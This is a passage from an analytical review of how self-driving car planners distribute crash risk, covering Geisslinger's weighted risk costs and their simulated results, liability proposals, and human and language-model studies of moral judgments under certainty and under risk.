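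The power γ is meant to bring the maximin cost into the same range as the other costs. In this example, with equal weights, γ would have to be at least 63. A harm of 0.9 would then count as 0.0013, a harm of 0.99 as 0.53 and a harm of 1 still as 1. The power therefore makes the maximin cost negligible for nearly all but the very worst collisions, rather than shrinking it evenly. Multiplying the maximin cost by a small weight would be simpler and more predictable.

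Geisslinger and colleagues knew that each principle fails when used alone. In one of their examples, a planner using only maximin would inflict a certain harm of 0.99 on any number of people rather than expose one person to a 1 per cent chance of a harm of 1. In another, a planner using only equality would choose two certain deaths over a tiny chance of a scratch for one person and no risk for the other. They conclude that a planner should combine the principles. But if the weights are wrong, combining the principles only hides these failures.

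Because of the equality term, the total cost can fall when a change makes one person worse off and helps nobody. If the risk to the safest of n road users rises by a small amount d, the average risk rises by d/n and the average difference in risk falls by 2d/n. The total cost therefore falls whenever the equality weight, w_E, is more than half the weight on average risk, w_B. The equal weights in the 2023 test have this fault. The weights that Geisslinger used later, 0.53 for average risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for maximin, avoid it.

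The equality term also covers only collisions that involve the car, so a cyclist gets no extra protection for already being in danger from other traffic.

### Less weight for those who cause the danger

The responsibility term reduces the weight of a person's risk if that person helped create it. In the preprint, this term, J_R, is the sum of r × R over all road users, where r is a person's degree of responsibility, from 0 up to but not including 1.

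Suppose a pedestrian runs into the road against a red light. If the car brakes in its lane, the pedestrian's risk is 0.05 and the passenger's is 0.01. If it swerves, the pedestrian's risk is 0.01 and the passenger's is 0.04. Swerving has the lower average risk, 0.025 against 0.030. But if the pedestrian has an r of 0.5, only half of their risk counts. The average is then 0.0175 for braking and 0.0225 for swerving, so the car brakes in its lane.

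These scores divide J_R by the number of road users, as J_B does. The preprint omits that division. With two road users, each person's risk has a weight of one half in J_B, so an r of 0.6 would give the pedestrian's risk a weight of −0.1, and endangering the pedestrian would improve the car's score. Geisslinger's dissertation adds the division and explains that the term must never make the car seek to punish anyone. This fixes the problem for the average risk, but the equality term can still cause it. With the later weights, if the person at fault also has the lowest risk and an r above about 0.55, raising that person's risk again improves the car's score.

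To assign responsibility, the planner calculates the area that each road user can physically and legally reach. Road users are responsible for a collision if it could happen only if they left that area. The planner also assigns motor vehicles a small responsibility for their mass, whatever their drivers do. One argument for considering responsibility is deterrence, since pedestrians might otherwise step in front of self-driving cars, knowing that the cars will stop.

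Deterrence is a weak reason to accept a higher chance of serious injury to a pedestrian, especially a child who does not know the rule. The planner also cannot determine why someone broke the rule. The designers mention the philosopher Antti Kauppinen's contrast between a careless pedestrian and one who is running for his life. A driver may also swerve to avoid something that the car's sensors cannot detect. Small values of r would limit the damage from such mistakes, but the designers do not specify the values.

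### The maximum acceptable risk

The limit in the planner's second step, R_max, works like a probability threshold with a fallback. If at least one trajectory stays within the limit, the planner excludes those that exceed it. If none does, it chooses by risk alone, without considering comfort or travel time, until a valid trajectory becomes available. The car therefore always has an option, and the planner still distinguishes a slight breach of the limit from a serious one.

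Geisslinger illustrates the limit with a slow scooter on a country road with heavy oncoming traffic. Without a limit, the car overtakes because the time saved outweighs the risk. A limit of one in ten million keeps it behind the scooter, although nobody programmed a rule about overtaking. This works only if the planner looks far enough ahead. If it plans only one second ahead, the car can start to overtake before the planner has detected the danger.

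Risk accumulates over a journey even if each plan stays within the limit. If R means the probability of a serious injury, a car that stayed exactly at a limit of one in 100,000 in each two-second interval of an hour's drive would have a 1.8 per cent chance of seriously injuring someone. Most intervals carry far less risk, but a regulator who wants to cap the risk per hour or per kilometre needs a separate rule.

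A lower limit is not always safer either. In Geisslinger's simulations, total harm was 15.21 without a limit and fell to 12.00 with a limit of one in 100,000, but rose to 12.73 when the limit was one in a million. He attributes the rise to the other simulated vehicles, which never react and may hit a car that slows down.

*Maximum acceptable risk as criterion for decision making* (2023) makes a first attempt to set the limit by comparing self-driving cars with other kinds of transport. Such comparisons are most convincing for passengers, who can choose between a car and a train. Pedestrians have made no such choice, so a limit that is fair to passengers may be too high for people outside the car.

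### Two thousand simulated scenarios

The designers tested the planner in 2,000 traffic scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others built to be dangerous. They left out the responsibility term because the other road users in the simulation follow fixed paths. Geisslinger's dissertation repeats the test with the later weights and gives the total harm, the sum of H over all collisions. Subtracting the harm to pedestrians and cyclists from the harm to everyone outside the car gives the figures for other vehicles.

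| What the planner minimises, besides delay and leaving its lane | People in the car | People in other vehicles | Pedestrians and cyclists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No risk cost | 12.30 | 8.63 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Risk to its own passengers | 8.97 | 3.16 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Average risk | 9.32 | 4.00 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Inequality of risk | 14.74 | 4.61 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Greatest possible harm | 16.26 | 6.55 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
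| All three, with weights 0.53, 0.12 and 0.35 | 9.48 | 4.23 | 1.50 | 15.21 |

Taking risk into account at all nearly halves the total harm. Compared with the selfish planner, the combined planner reduces the total by only 2 per cent, but it more than halves the harm to pedestrians and cyclists. People in its own car suffer slightly more harm, and people in other vehicles suffer a third more.

The case for combining three principles is weaker. Minimising only average risk protected pedestrians and cyclists almost as well as the combined planner did, and led to less total harm. Maximin alone was hardly better than ignoring risk. Equality alone protected pedestrians and cyclists best, but total harm was a third higher than with the combined planner.

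These figures do not predict accident rates. The scenarios are so hard that the winning programs in a 2023 competition solved at most half of them, and small differences between the figures may depend on a few crashes. In February 2023, TUM, the university where the designers worked, was planning road tests with a research vehicle called EDGAR (TUM, 2023), but Geisslinger's dissertation reports only simulations.

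### Later planners

Wei and Wang (2023), in *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network*, gave the planner a better prediction network and added a penalty for high total risk. In their 2,000 scenarios, the share of journeys completed rose from 70.70 to 77.95 per cent. Total harm fell from 22.35 to 18.16, but harm to pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users rose from 3.11 to 3.45. Wei and Wang suggest that the weight on total risk may be too high. Because they changed the network and the penalty together, the test cannot separate the effects of the two.

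*Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) uses the same harm formula and the same costs for average risk, equality and maximin, but leaves out responsibility. Its program, EthicAR, learns to drive by trial and error instead of comparing trajectories by cost at each step. It earns rewards for progress, speed and smoothness, while its expected total risk cost has to stay below a limit. During training, the penalty for risk rises as long as the program exceeds this limit. High risks are rare, so the program replays dangerous moments more often than ordinary ones.

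Li and Okhrin trained the program on 1,300 scenarios recorded in American cities and tested it on 75 others. The table compares this program with one trained without a risk cost.

| Program | Average risk to the car | Average risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| No risk cost | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Selfish, limit 0.6 | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Ethical, limit 0.6 | 0.029 | 0.071 |
| Selfish, limit 1.0 | 0.025 | 0.119 |
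| Ethical, limit 1.0 | 0.031 | 0.099 |

Li and Okhrin conclude that protecting others also protects the car. This was true at limits of 0.6 and 0.75, but at 1.0 the selfish version was safer for the car. The results also varied so much between scenarios that the smaller differences may be due to chance.

A more serious weakness is that EthicAR sets the probability of a collision to zero unless the car's planned path overlaps with the other road user's most likely path. It therefore assigns no risk to a plan that is expected to pass a cyclist with ten centimetres to spare. This shortcut reduces computing time, but it removes the small shifts of risk between a cyclist and a truck that motivated these planners.

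### Who sets the numbers

The 2023 paper uses equal weights only as an example and says a social consensus should determine the real ones. The later weights are averages from an online survey of 247 people. As Geisslinger admits, an average is a compromise, which is not the same as a setting everybody can accept.

Owners could also choose their car's setting themselves. Geisslinger and colleagues describe a proposal for an "ethical knob" that ranges from altruist to egoist, with egoists paying higher insurance premiums. These premiums would not make cyclists any safer. Other authors want one compulsory setting because they think it would serve everybody's interests best. EU legislation from 2022, which Geisslinger summarises, already rules out some of these settings, because it forbids fully automated vehicles from prioritising the protection of their passengers over that of people outside.

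These debates are about how to divide risk between people. How much risk to accept for a faster journey matters at least as much, and nobody asked the public about that. In Geisslinger's tests, the weight of risk against speed came from experiments with an ordinary planner. Li and Okhrin's rewards contain a similar judgement. The program loses 15 points for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, the same as for leaving the road, and earns 25 for reaching the destination. The separate risk cost makes up for some of this, but only until the program meets the limit on that cost.

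### Whether this avoids weighing lives

Geisslinger and colleagues present risk as a way past the trolley problem. On their view, a car decides only who faces a greater risk of being sacrificed, not whom to sacrifice. Yet they also apply their formula to the trolley problem by setting every probability and every harm to 1. Equality and maximin then produce ties, while the average risk is lower if the car kills one person instead of five. The car therefore kills the one whenever w_B, the weight on average risk, is above zero.

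The formula would make the same choice if each probability were 0.5 or 0.001, so it weighs one person against five at every level of risk, and the trolley problem is only the extreme case. A defender can reply that small risks are morally different because people who face them can still expect to benefit from traffic, while someone facing certain death cannot. This is a good reason to accept small risks, but no term in the formula changes when the risk becomes large. R_max comes closest, but it stops excluding trajectories once they all exceed it.

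Geisslinger argues that the planner respects the German ban on offsetting victims. The Ethics Commission allows programming that reduces the number of victims if it lowers everyone's risk to the same extent, and he considers this condition met. His own results suggest otherwise, because the groups did not benefit equally. Compared with the planner that ignored risk, the combined planner reduced harm by 23 per cent for people in the car, 51 per cent for people in other vehicles and 81 per cent for pedestrians and cyclists. Compared with the selfish planner, it left two of the three groups worse off.

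How a planner weighs lives is also hard to see on the road. Geisslinger found that the selfish and ethical planners' trajectories hardly differ in a single scenario, although the harm they cause differs over thousands of scenarios. A witness to a crash could not tell which planner was driving, but an inspector with access to the program could, because the weights are written down, unlike a human driver's priorities. Spreading risk therefore hides the weighing from the people it affects, unless manufacturers have to publish their weights and the resulting harm to each group.

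### Permitted risk and public liability

Even a car that follows approved weights and limits will sometimes kill someone. Lawyers in the German tradition use the term "permitted risk" for a danger that society tolerates because of an activity's benefits. *Ito on Permitted Risk in the Age of Autonomous Driving* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) reports the lawyer Keiichi Ito's argument that this doctrine has always been lopsided, because society as a whole benefits from motor traffic while individual drivers bear almost all of the burden when the risk leads to an accident. Ito thinks this becomes untenable once software replaces the driver's judgement.

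Ito proposes that the law treat accidents involving self-driving cars as justified, on a ground not yet found in any statute. The public authorities that approve and supervise the technology would become liable instead. Manufacturers would pay into a fund modelled on compensation for nuclear damage.

The proposal is attractive for a planner with a maximum acceptable risk because the authority that approved the limit would have to answer for its results, and an injured cyclist would not have to find the fault in the software. The proposal would also compensate people who bear the risk without using the cars. However, manufacturers would have less reason to make their cars safer if they all paid the same contribution, so the payments should depend on each manufacturer's accident record.

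Calling the accidents justified is harder to defend, since it conflicts with the Ethics Commission's view that every killing by an automated vehicle is a wrong. Compensating victims from a fund doesn't require denying this. The justification would also need limits, because a car can exceed R_max for different reasons. If a child runs out from behind a parked van, every trajectory may be too risky even though the planner made no mistake. But if the car was driving too fast past a row of parked vans, its speed created the emergency, and an approved limit on each two-second plan would not excuse that.

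## What people and language models judge under certainty and under risk

The weights in Geisslinger's later tests came from an online survey. A designer who uses a survey to set weights needs to know how people judge options whose outcomes are uncertain, but most experiments tell people exactly who will die. The largest is the Moral Machine, a website that collected almost 40 million judgments about unavoidable crashes from people in 233 countries. Krügel explains in a 2024 dissertation that visitors to the site knew each victim's characteristics and fate for certain. Critics suspect that people would judge quite differently if the deaths were only probable.

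### Giving the five a chance to escape

Krügel and Uhl tested this suspicion in *Autonomous vehicles and moral judgments under risk* (2022), which reports three online studies with 1,011 people in the United States. Each person judged one dilemma. In the standard trolley problem, 92 per cent would divert the trolley from five people onto a track where it kills one. When the five had a 1 per cent chance of getting out of the way, 91 per cent would still divert it. The second study raised that chance to 20, 50 and then 80 per cent, and the share who would divert the trolley fell gradually to 49 per cent.

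The table compares these results with three possible rules, on the assumption that the five live or die together.

| Chance that the five die if the trolley runs on | Fewest expected deaths | Maximin | Lowest chance that anybody dies | People who would divert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | divert (1 death instead of 5) | divert | either | 92% |
| 99% | divert (1 instead of 4.95) | divert | let it run | 91% |
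| 20% | either (1 in both cases) | divert | let it run | 49% |

Hardly anyone can have followed the last rule, because it rules out diverting the trolley if the five have any chance of escape. Maximin fits poorly in the bottom row, where about half of the respondents let the trolley run. Expected deaths fits all three rows, but not the gradual decline in support for diverting the trolley between them. If the five have an even chance of dying, letting the trolley run still leads to 2.5 expected deaths instead of one, so under this rule support should not yet have fallen. Some respondents may be willing to kill somebody only if it saves more than one or two lives on average.

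The decline also doesn't show that anyone multiplies lives by probabilities. Each person saw only one version, so the results would look the same if everyone had a sharp cut-off but the cut-offs differed from person to person.

In the third study, an empty self-driving car had to endanger either five road workers or one. The risk to the single worker was always 1 per cent, while the risk to the five was 1, 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2 per cent. When the risks were equal, 90 per cent would endanger the single worker. This share fell as the risk to the five fell, in almost the same way as in the trolley cases. Dividing every probability by a hundred therefore made little difference, just as it would in Geisslinger's planner.

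Shenhav and Greene (2010) come closer to showing how individuals combine the number of lives at stake with the probability of losing them. People in a brain scanner judged versions of a rescue dilemma in which one person would die so that a rescuer could reach a larger group. The size of the group and the probability that it would die without help varied between versions. Judgments depended on both, and activity in brain regions that also respond to the value of goods such as money varied with the combination of the two. This is evidence about how people reach such judgments, but it does not show that the judgments are correct.

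*How should autonomous cars drive?* (Meder et al., 2019) found that people also care which manoeuvre the car makes. In the scenarios, the car could brake in its lane or swerve, and either action might hit someone, with a known or unknown probability. Many people treated staying in the lane as the default, even when swerving had the lower expected loss. After an accident, they also judged staying in the lane less harshly than swerving. A rule that only counts expected deaths would not favour staying in the lane by default.

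### Choosing a position in traffic

A car in ordinary traffic can usually take many positions instead of two. In their German survey, Krügel and Uhl showed people a self-driving car between two other vehicles and let them move it with a slider that had 99 positions. A crash was very unlikely but would kill everyone involved. The middle position made a crash least likely, and moving towards either vehicle raised the chance of hitting it. Each respondent judged one of 29 situations, which differed in the number of people in each vehicle, whether one of the vehicles was a bicycle, and whether the respondent was a passenger in the self-driving car.

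On average, people moved the car away from the fuller vehicle, accepting more crashes to make the worst crash less likely. The shift was modest. When one side had five people and the other had one, observers moved the car about nine positions further than when each side had one person, and passengers moved it about eight positions further. The difference between observers and passengers was not statistically significant.

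A passenger who valued all lives equally would move the car less than an observer would. With a passenger on board, hitting the fuller vehicle kills six people and hitting the other kills two, so the ratio of deaths is 3 to 1 instead of 5 to 1. The passengers in the survey therefore showed no sign of favouring themselves. They had also understood the task. In a follow-up, Krügel and Uhl asked 51 of them where a passenger would be safest, and the average answer was almost exactly the middle.

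People gave cyclists slightly more room than a car with one person in it, although a crash would have been equally deadly for both. Krügel and Uhl also asked how much people would pay for a coin toss that might win them 100 euros. People offered only 12.86 euros on average, but a person's caution about money did not predict where they put the car. A designer who wants to follow people's own attitudes to risk, as Buchak recommends, therefore can't infer their attitudes to road deaths from how they gamble.

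The sample is a weakness. Krügel and Uhl started with 4,104 people, and only the 1,807 who answered two comprehension questions correctly could complete the survey. The screening makes the answers more meaningful, but a sample that was representative at the start may no longer be after losing 56 per cent of its members, who also use the roads.

The willingness of passengers to take on risk seems to conflict with the best-known result in this field. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) described crashes whose outcomes were certain to people recruited online. In one case, 20 pedestrians appear in front of a car on a bridge, and the car can either kill them or plunge into the river with the respondent and a relative inside. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reuses this case to test language models.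 Respondents in the 2016 study thought that cars should minimise deaths, but preferred to buy one that protected its passengers. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma because people want others to own the self-sacrificing cars.

Krügel and Uhl conclude that people are more altruistic when outcomes are risky. They compare this to rescuing a child from a burning building, which more people would attempt if they had some chance of surviving. This is plausible, but the two sets of results differ in more than certainty. Bonnefon and colleagues asked which car people would buy, while Krügel and Uhl asked where a car should drive. The respondents also came from different populations, and moving a slider a few positions is far less bad for an imaginary passenger than drowning.

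The contrast is also weaker when the questions are more alike. In Bonnefon and colleagues' study, even people who imagined themselves in the car tended to think it more moral to sacrifice the passengers, though less strongly than observers did. People were selfish mainly when asked about buying a car, a question the German survey did not include. A controlled test would randomly assign people to a version of the same dilemma with either certain or risky outcomes and ask both groups the same questions.

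de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021), in *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, came closer to such a test. In four experiments, people programmed their own car to save either its driver or five pedestrians, and the experimenters varied the risk of injury. Most people saved the pedestrians, but the perceived risk affected how many did so.

### Testing language models with certain outcomes

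Most moral tests of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, state the outcomes as certain. In *Pull or Not to Pull?*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave 27 trolley problems to 14 models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. They presented each problem in ten ways, nine of which told the model to follow a particular moral outlook. The models pulled the lever 66 per cent of the time without such an instruction, 82 per cent when told to reason as utilitarians and 31 per cent when told to put family first.

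Ding and colleagues compared the models' answers with millions of votes from an online game. All the models would sacrifice themselves to save five people. A table in the paper shows only 38 per cent of players doing so, but the text reports 82 per cent support for self-sacrifice, so the paper's overall figures for agreement with the public may be unreliable.

Such tests can show how a model ranks outcomes, how easily an instruction changes the ranking, and whether the type of act affects the model's judgments. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025) gave GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Grok 4 and five other models both the lever and the footbridge versions of the trolley problem, which involve different acts but the same number of deaths.

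But these tests cannot show how a model handles risk. A model that always diverts the trolley from five people to one may be minimising expected deaths or following maximin. The two rules give different answers only when the five are likely to survive, and a test with certain outcomes never includes that case.

Varying the number of lives at stake does not show how a model treats risk. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) varied the ratio of lives saved to lives lost from 1:10 to 10:1. When the dilemma was presented in words, the probability that LLaMA-3.2-90B would act rose from 0.1 to 0.6. When it was presented in pictures, many models became less sensitive to the ratio, and one acted almost every time. The number of lives can therefore affect a model's choice, but a model could respond to that number and still ignore probabilities. *Scaling Laws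 for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how closely models match average human preferences in up to 10,000 car dilemmas. Even a perfect match would not show that a model treats risk as people do.

In *Right vs. Right*, Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh (2024) took 1,730 dilemmas, such as whether to reveal a brother's affair, and added a bad result to the action the model had chosen and a good result to the alternative. GPT-4o changed its choice in 5.6 per cent of cases, while the much smaller Qwen2-7B did so in 31.9 per cent. Yuan and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models lean towards deontology. But the larger models may have already taken the obvious consequences into account, or judged them too minor to matter.

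The format of a test can also affect its results. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports that people often remain undecided in moral dilemmas, whereas models almost never do, even when the test allows it. A test that forces a choice would hide this difference. Testing only a single choice can also be misleading. *TPvG* (Zhang, Yu and Liu, 2026) describes a text simulation in which 11 models could keep money or spend it to reduce another person's electric shocks. The models kept an average of £0.36 when they made one choice, but £7.28 when they chose repeatedly. They kept £4.86 when they were given descriptions of how the other person reacted.

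### Testing language models with probabilities

A few experiments from 2025 and 2026 include probabilities. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes and calculated the utilities that best fitted their choices. They also included lotteries over those outcomes. Expected utility theory requires the utility of a lottery to equal the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes. The more capable a model was, the closer its utilities for lotteries came to this average.

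A model can be consistent in this way and still have unacceptable values. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. For a given group, utility also rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of lives. If the same utilities applied to risky rescues, a model would save four people for certain rather than take an even chance of saving one or ten, although the gamble saves 5.5 on average. This is a prediction from the curve that Mazeika and colleagues reported, and they did not test the choice itself.

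Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, had 20 models and 360 people choose between gambles for money. The models fell into two groups. Those trained to reason step by step, such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, mostly chose the gamble with the higher expected payoff. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose it much less reliably, and the order and wording of the options affected them more. Comparisons between related open models suggest that training in mathematics accounts for much of this difference. However, the gambles came with the value of each outcome, which a model has to judge for itself in a moral case.

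The choice of task seems to matter. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked seven models for advice in 240 situations, such as deciding whether to have a treatment or make an investment. The chance of success was 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent, and they stated either that chance or the matching chance of failure. The wording changed the advice in 32.4 per cent of cases, nearly always between a definite answer and "uncertain". The rate was 63 per cent for GPT-4o-mini, 33 per cent for GPT-5 and 23 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

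It was also 33 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models hardly affected by wording in Ge and colleagues' gambles. A model that can calculate an expected payoff may therefore still be inconsistent when judging whether a risk is worth taking. In a smaller test with three models, putting the probabilities into a standard form reduced the changes from 34.2 to 6.7 per cent. Zhang and colleagues' situations mostly concern a person's own prospects, so they provide little evidence about imposing risks on others.

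*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) includes a choice about other people's lives. In an outbreak that threatens 600 people, one programme saves 200 for certain, and another has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. Both save 200 people on average, so a model that maximises the expected number of survivors can choose either. But it should not change its choice when the first programme is described as letting 400 people die.

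The six models did choose the certain option less often when the wording mentioned losses, by 27 to 79 percentage points across four scenarios, three of which concerned money, equipment or forest. GPT-4.1's rate, for example, fell from 100 to 38 per cent. The gap usually shrank when the models were given more information about the options, but most of that information favoured the certain option, which may explain the change. One defence of the models is that "200 people are saved" leaves the fate of the other 400 open, while "400 people will die" does not.

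None of these experiments on models keeps the victims the same and varies only their chance of dying, as Krügel and Uhl did with people. Of the 750 dilemmas in *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), 150 offer a guaranteed option and one that fails half the time, but a single probability cannot show how a model's choice changes with the risk. To distinguish minimizing expected deaths from maximin, a test would need a case in which the five have, say, a 10 per cent chance of dying. Diverting the trolley would then kill one person instead of an expected 0.5, but maximin would still recommend it.

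These results are also a poor guide to how newer models handle gambles, because training affects that behavior. Developers have since released newer models than most of those tested, and the versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 that Chandramouli and Gernand tested in November 2026 dated from 2024 and 2025.

### Surveys as a source of values

The main argument for building public judgments into machines is that the public bears the risk. Krügel argues that citizens should therefore have a say in how cars distribute danger on the road. He notes, citing Hansson, that being able to calculate a risk does not qualify engineers to decide whether it is acceptable. Moral theory has not settled the question either. Surveys can also correct designers' assumptions. Many engineers think that a car should simply avoid collisions, but the German respondents accepted slightly more collisions to avoid the worst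 ones.

The most serious objection is that a survey is evidence of what people think, not of what is right. In the Moral Machine, people around the world strongly preferred to spare the young over the old, a distinction that the German Ethics Commission forbids. If the Commission is right, the majority is wrong, however many people are surveyed. Lundgren adds that public preferences may be racist. A designer could filter out such preferences, but would need a moral standard that the survey did not provide.

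It may also be unclear which opinion to build in. Bonnefon and colleagues' respondents approved of self-sacrificing cars but did not want to buy them. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) points out that the respondents also rejected laws requiring such cars. The paper warns against drawing early conclusions from these surveys. Few respondents have much experience of self-driving cars, so their views may change.

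Most surveys also record people's choices without their reasons, which interviews can help uncover. Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025), in *All things equal*, presented two crash dilemmas to 46 experts who design, deploy or regulate self-driving cars, then changed the details to find out which principles made them keep or change their opinions. However, experts may reason differently from the public, and interviews alone don't establish whether their reasons are good.

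Mazeika and colleagues simulated a citizens' assembly instead of surveying real people. They based the simulated citizens on profiles drawn from American census data, then trained a model to share the assembly's preferences. This reduced the model's political bias, but the preferences of simulated citizens are not direct evidence of public opinion.

However, designers sometimes need to know people's opinions. The best way to learn how much pain the woman in the bathroom would accept to avoid being seen undressed is to ask her, because the answer is a fact about her. If a risk is acceptable only when the people exposed to it agree, designers have to ask them too. But whether drivers may shift some of their risk onto cyclists does not depend only on how many drivers would like to, so even an accurate survey could not settle it.
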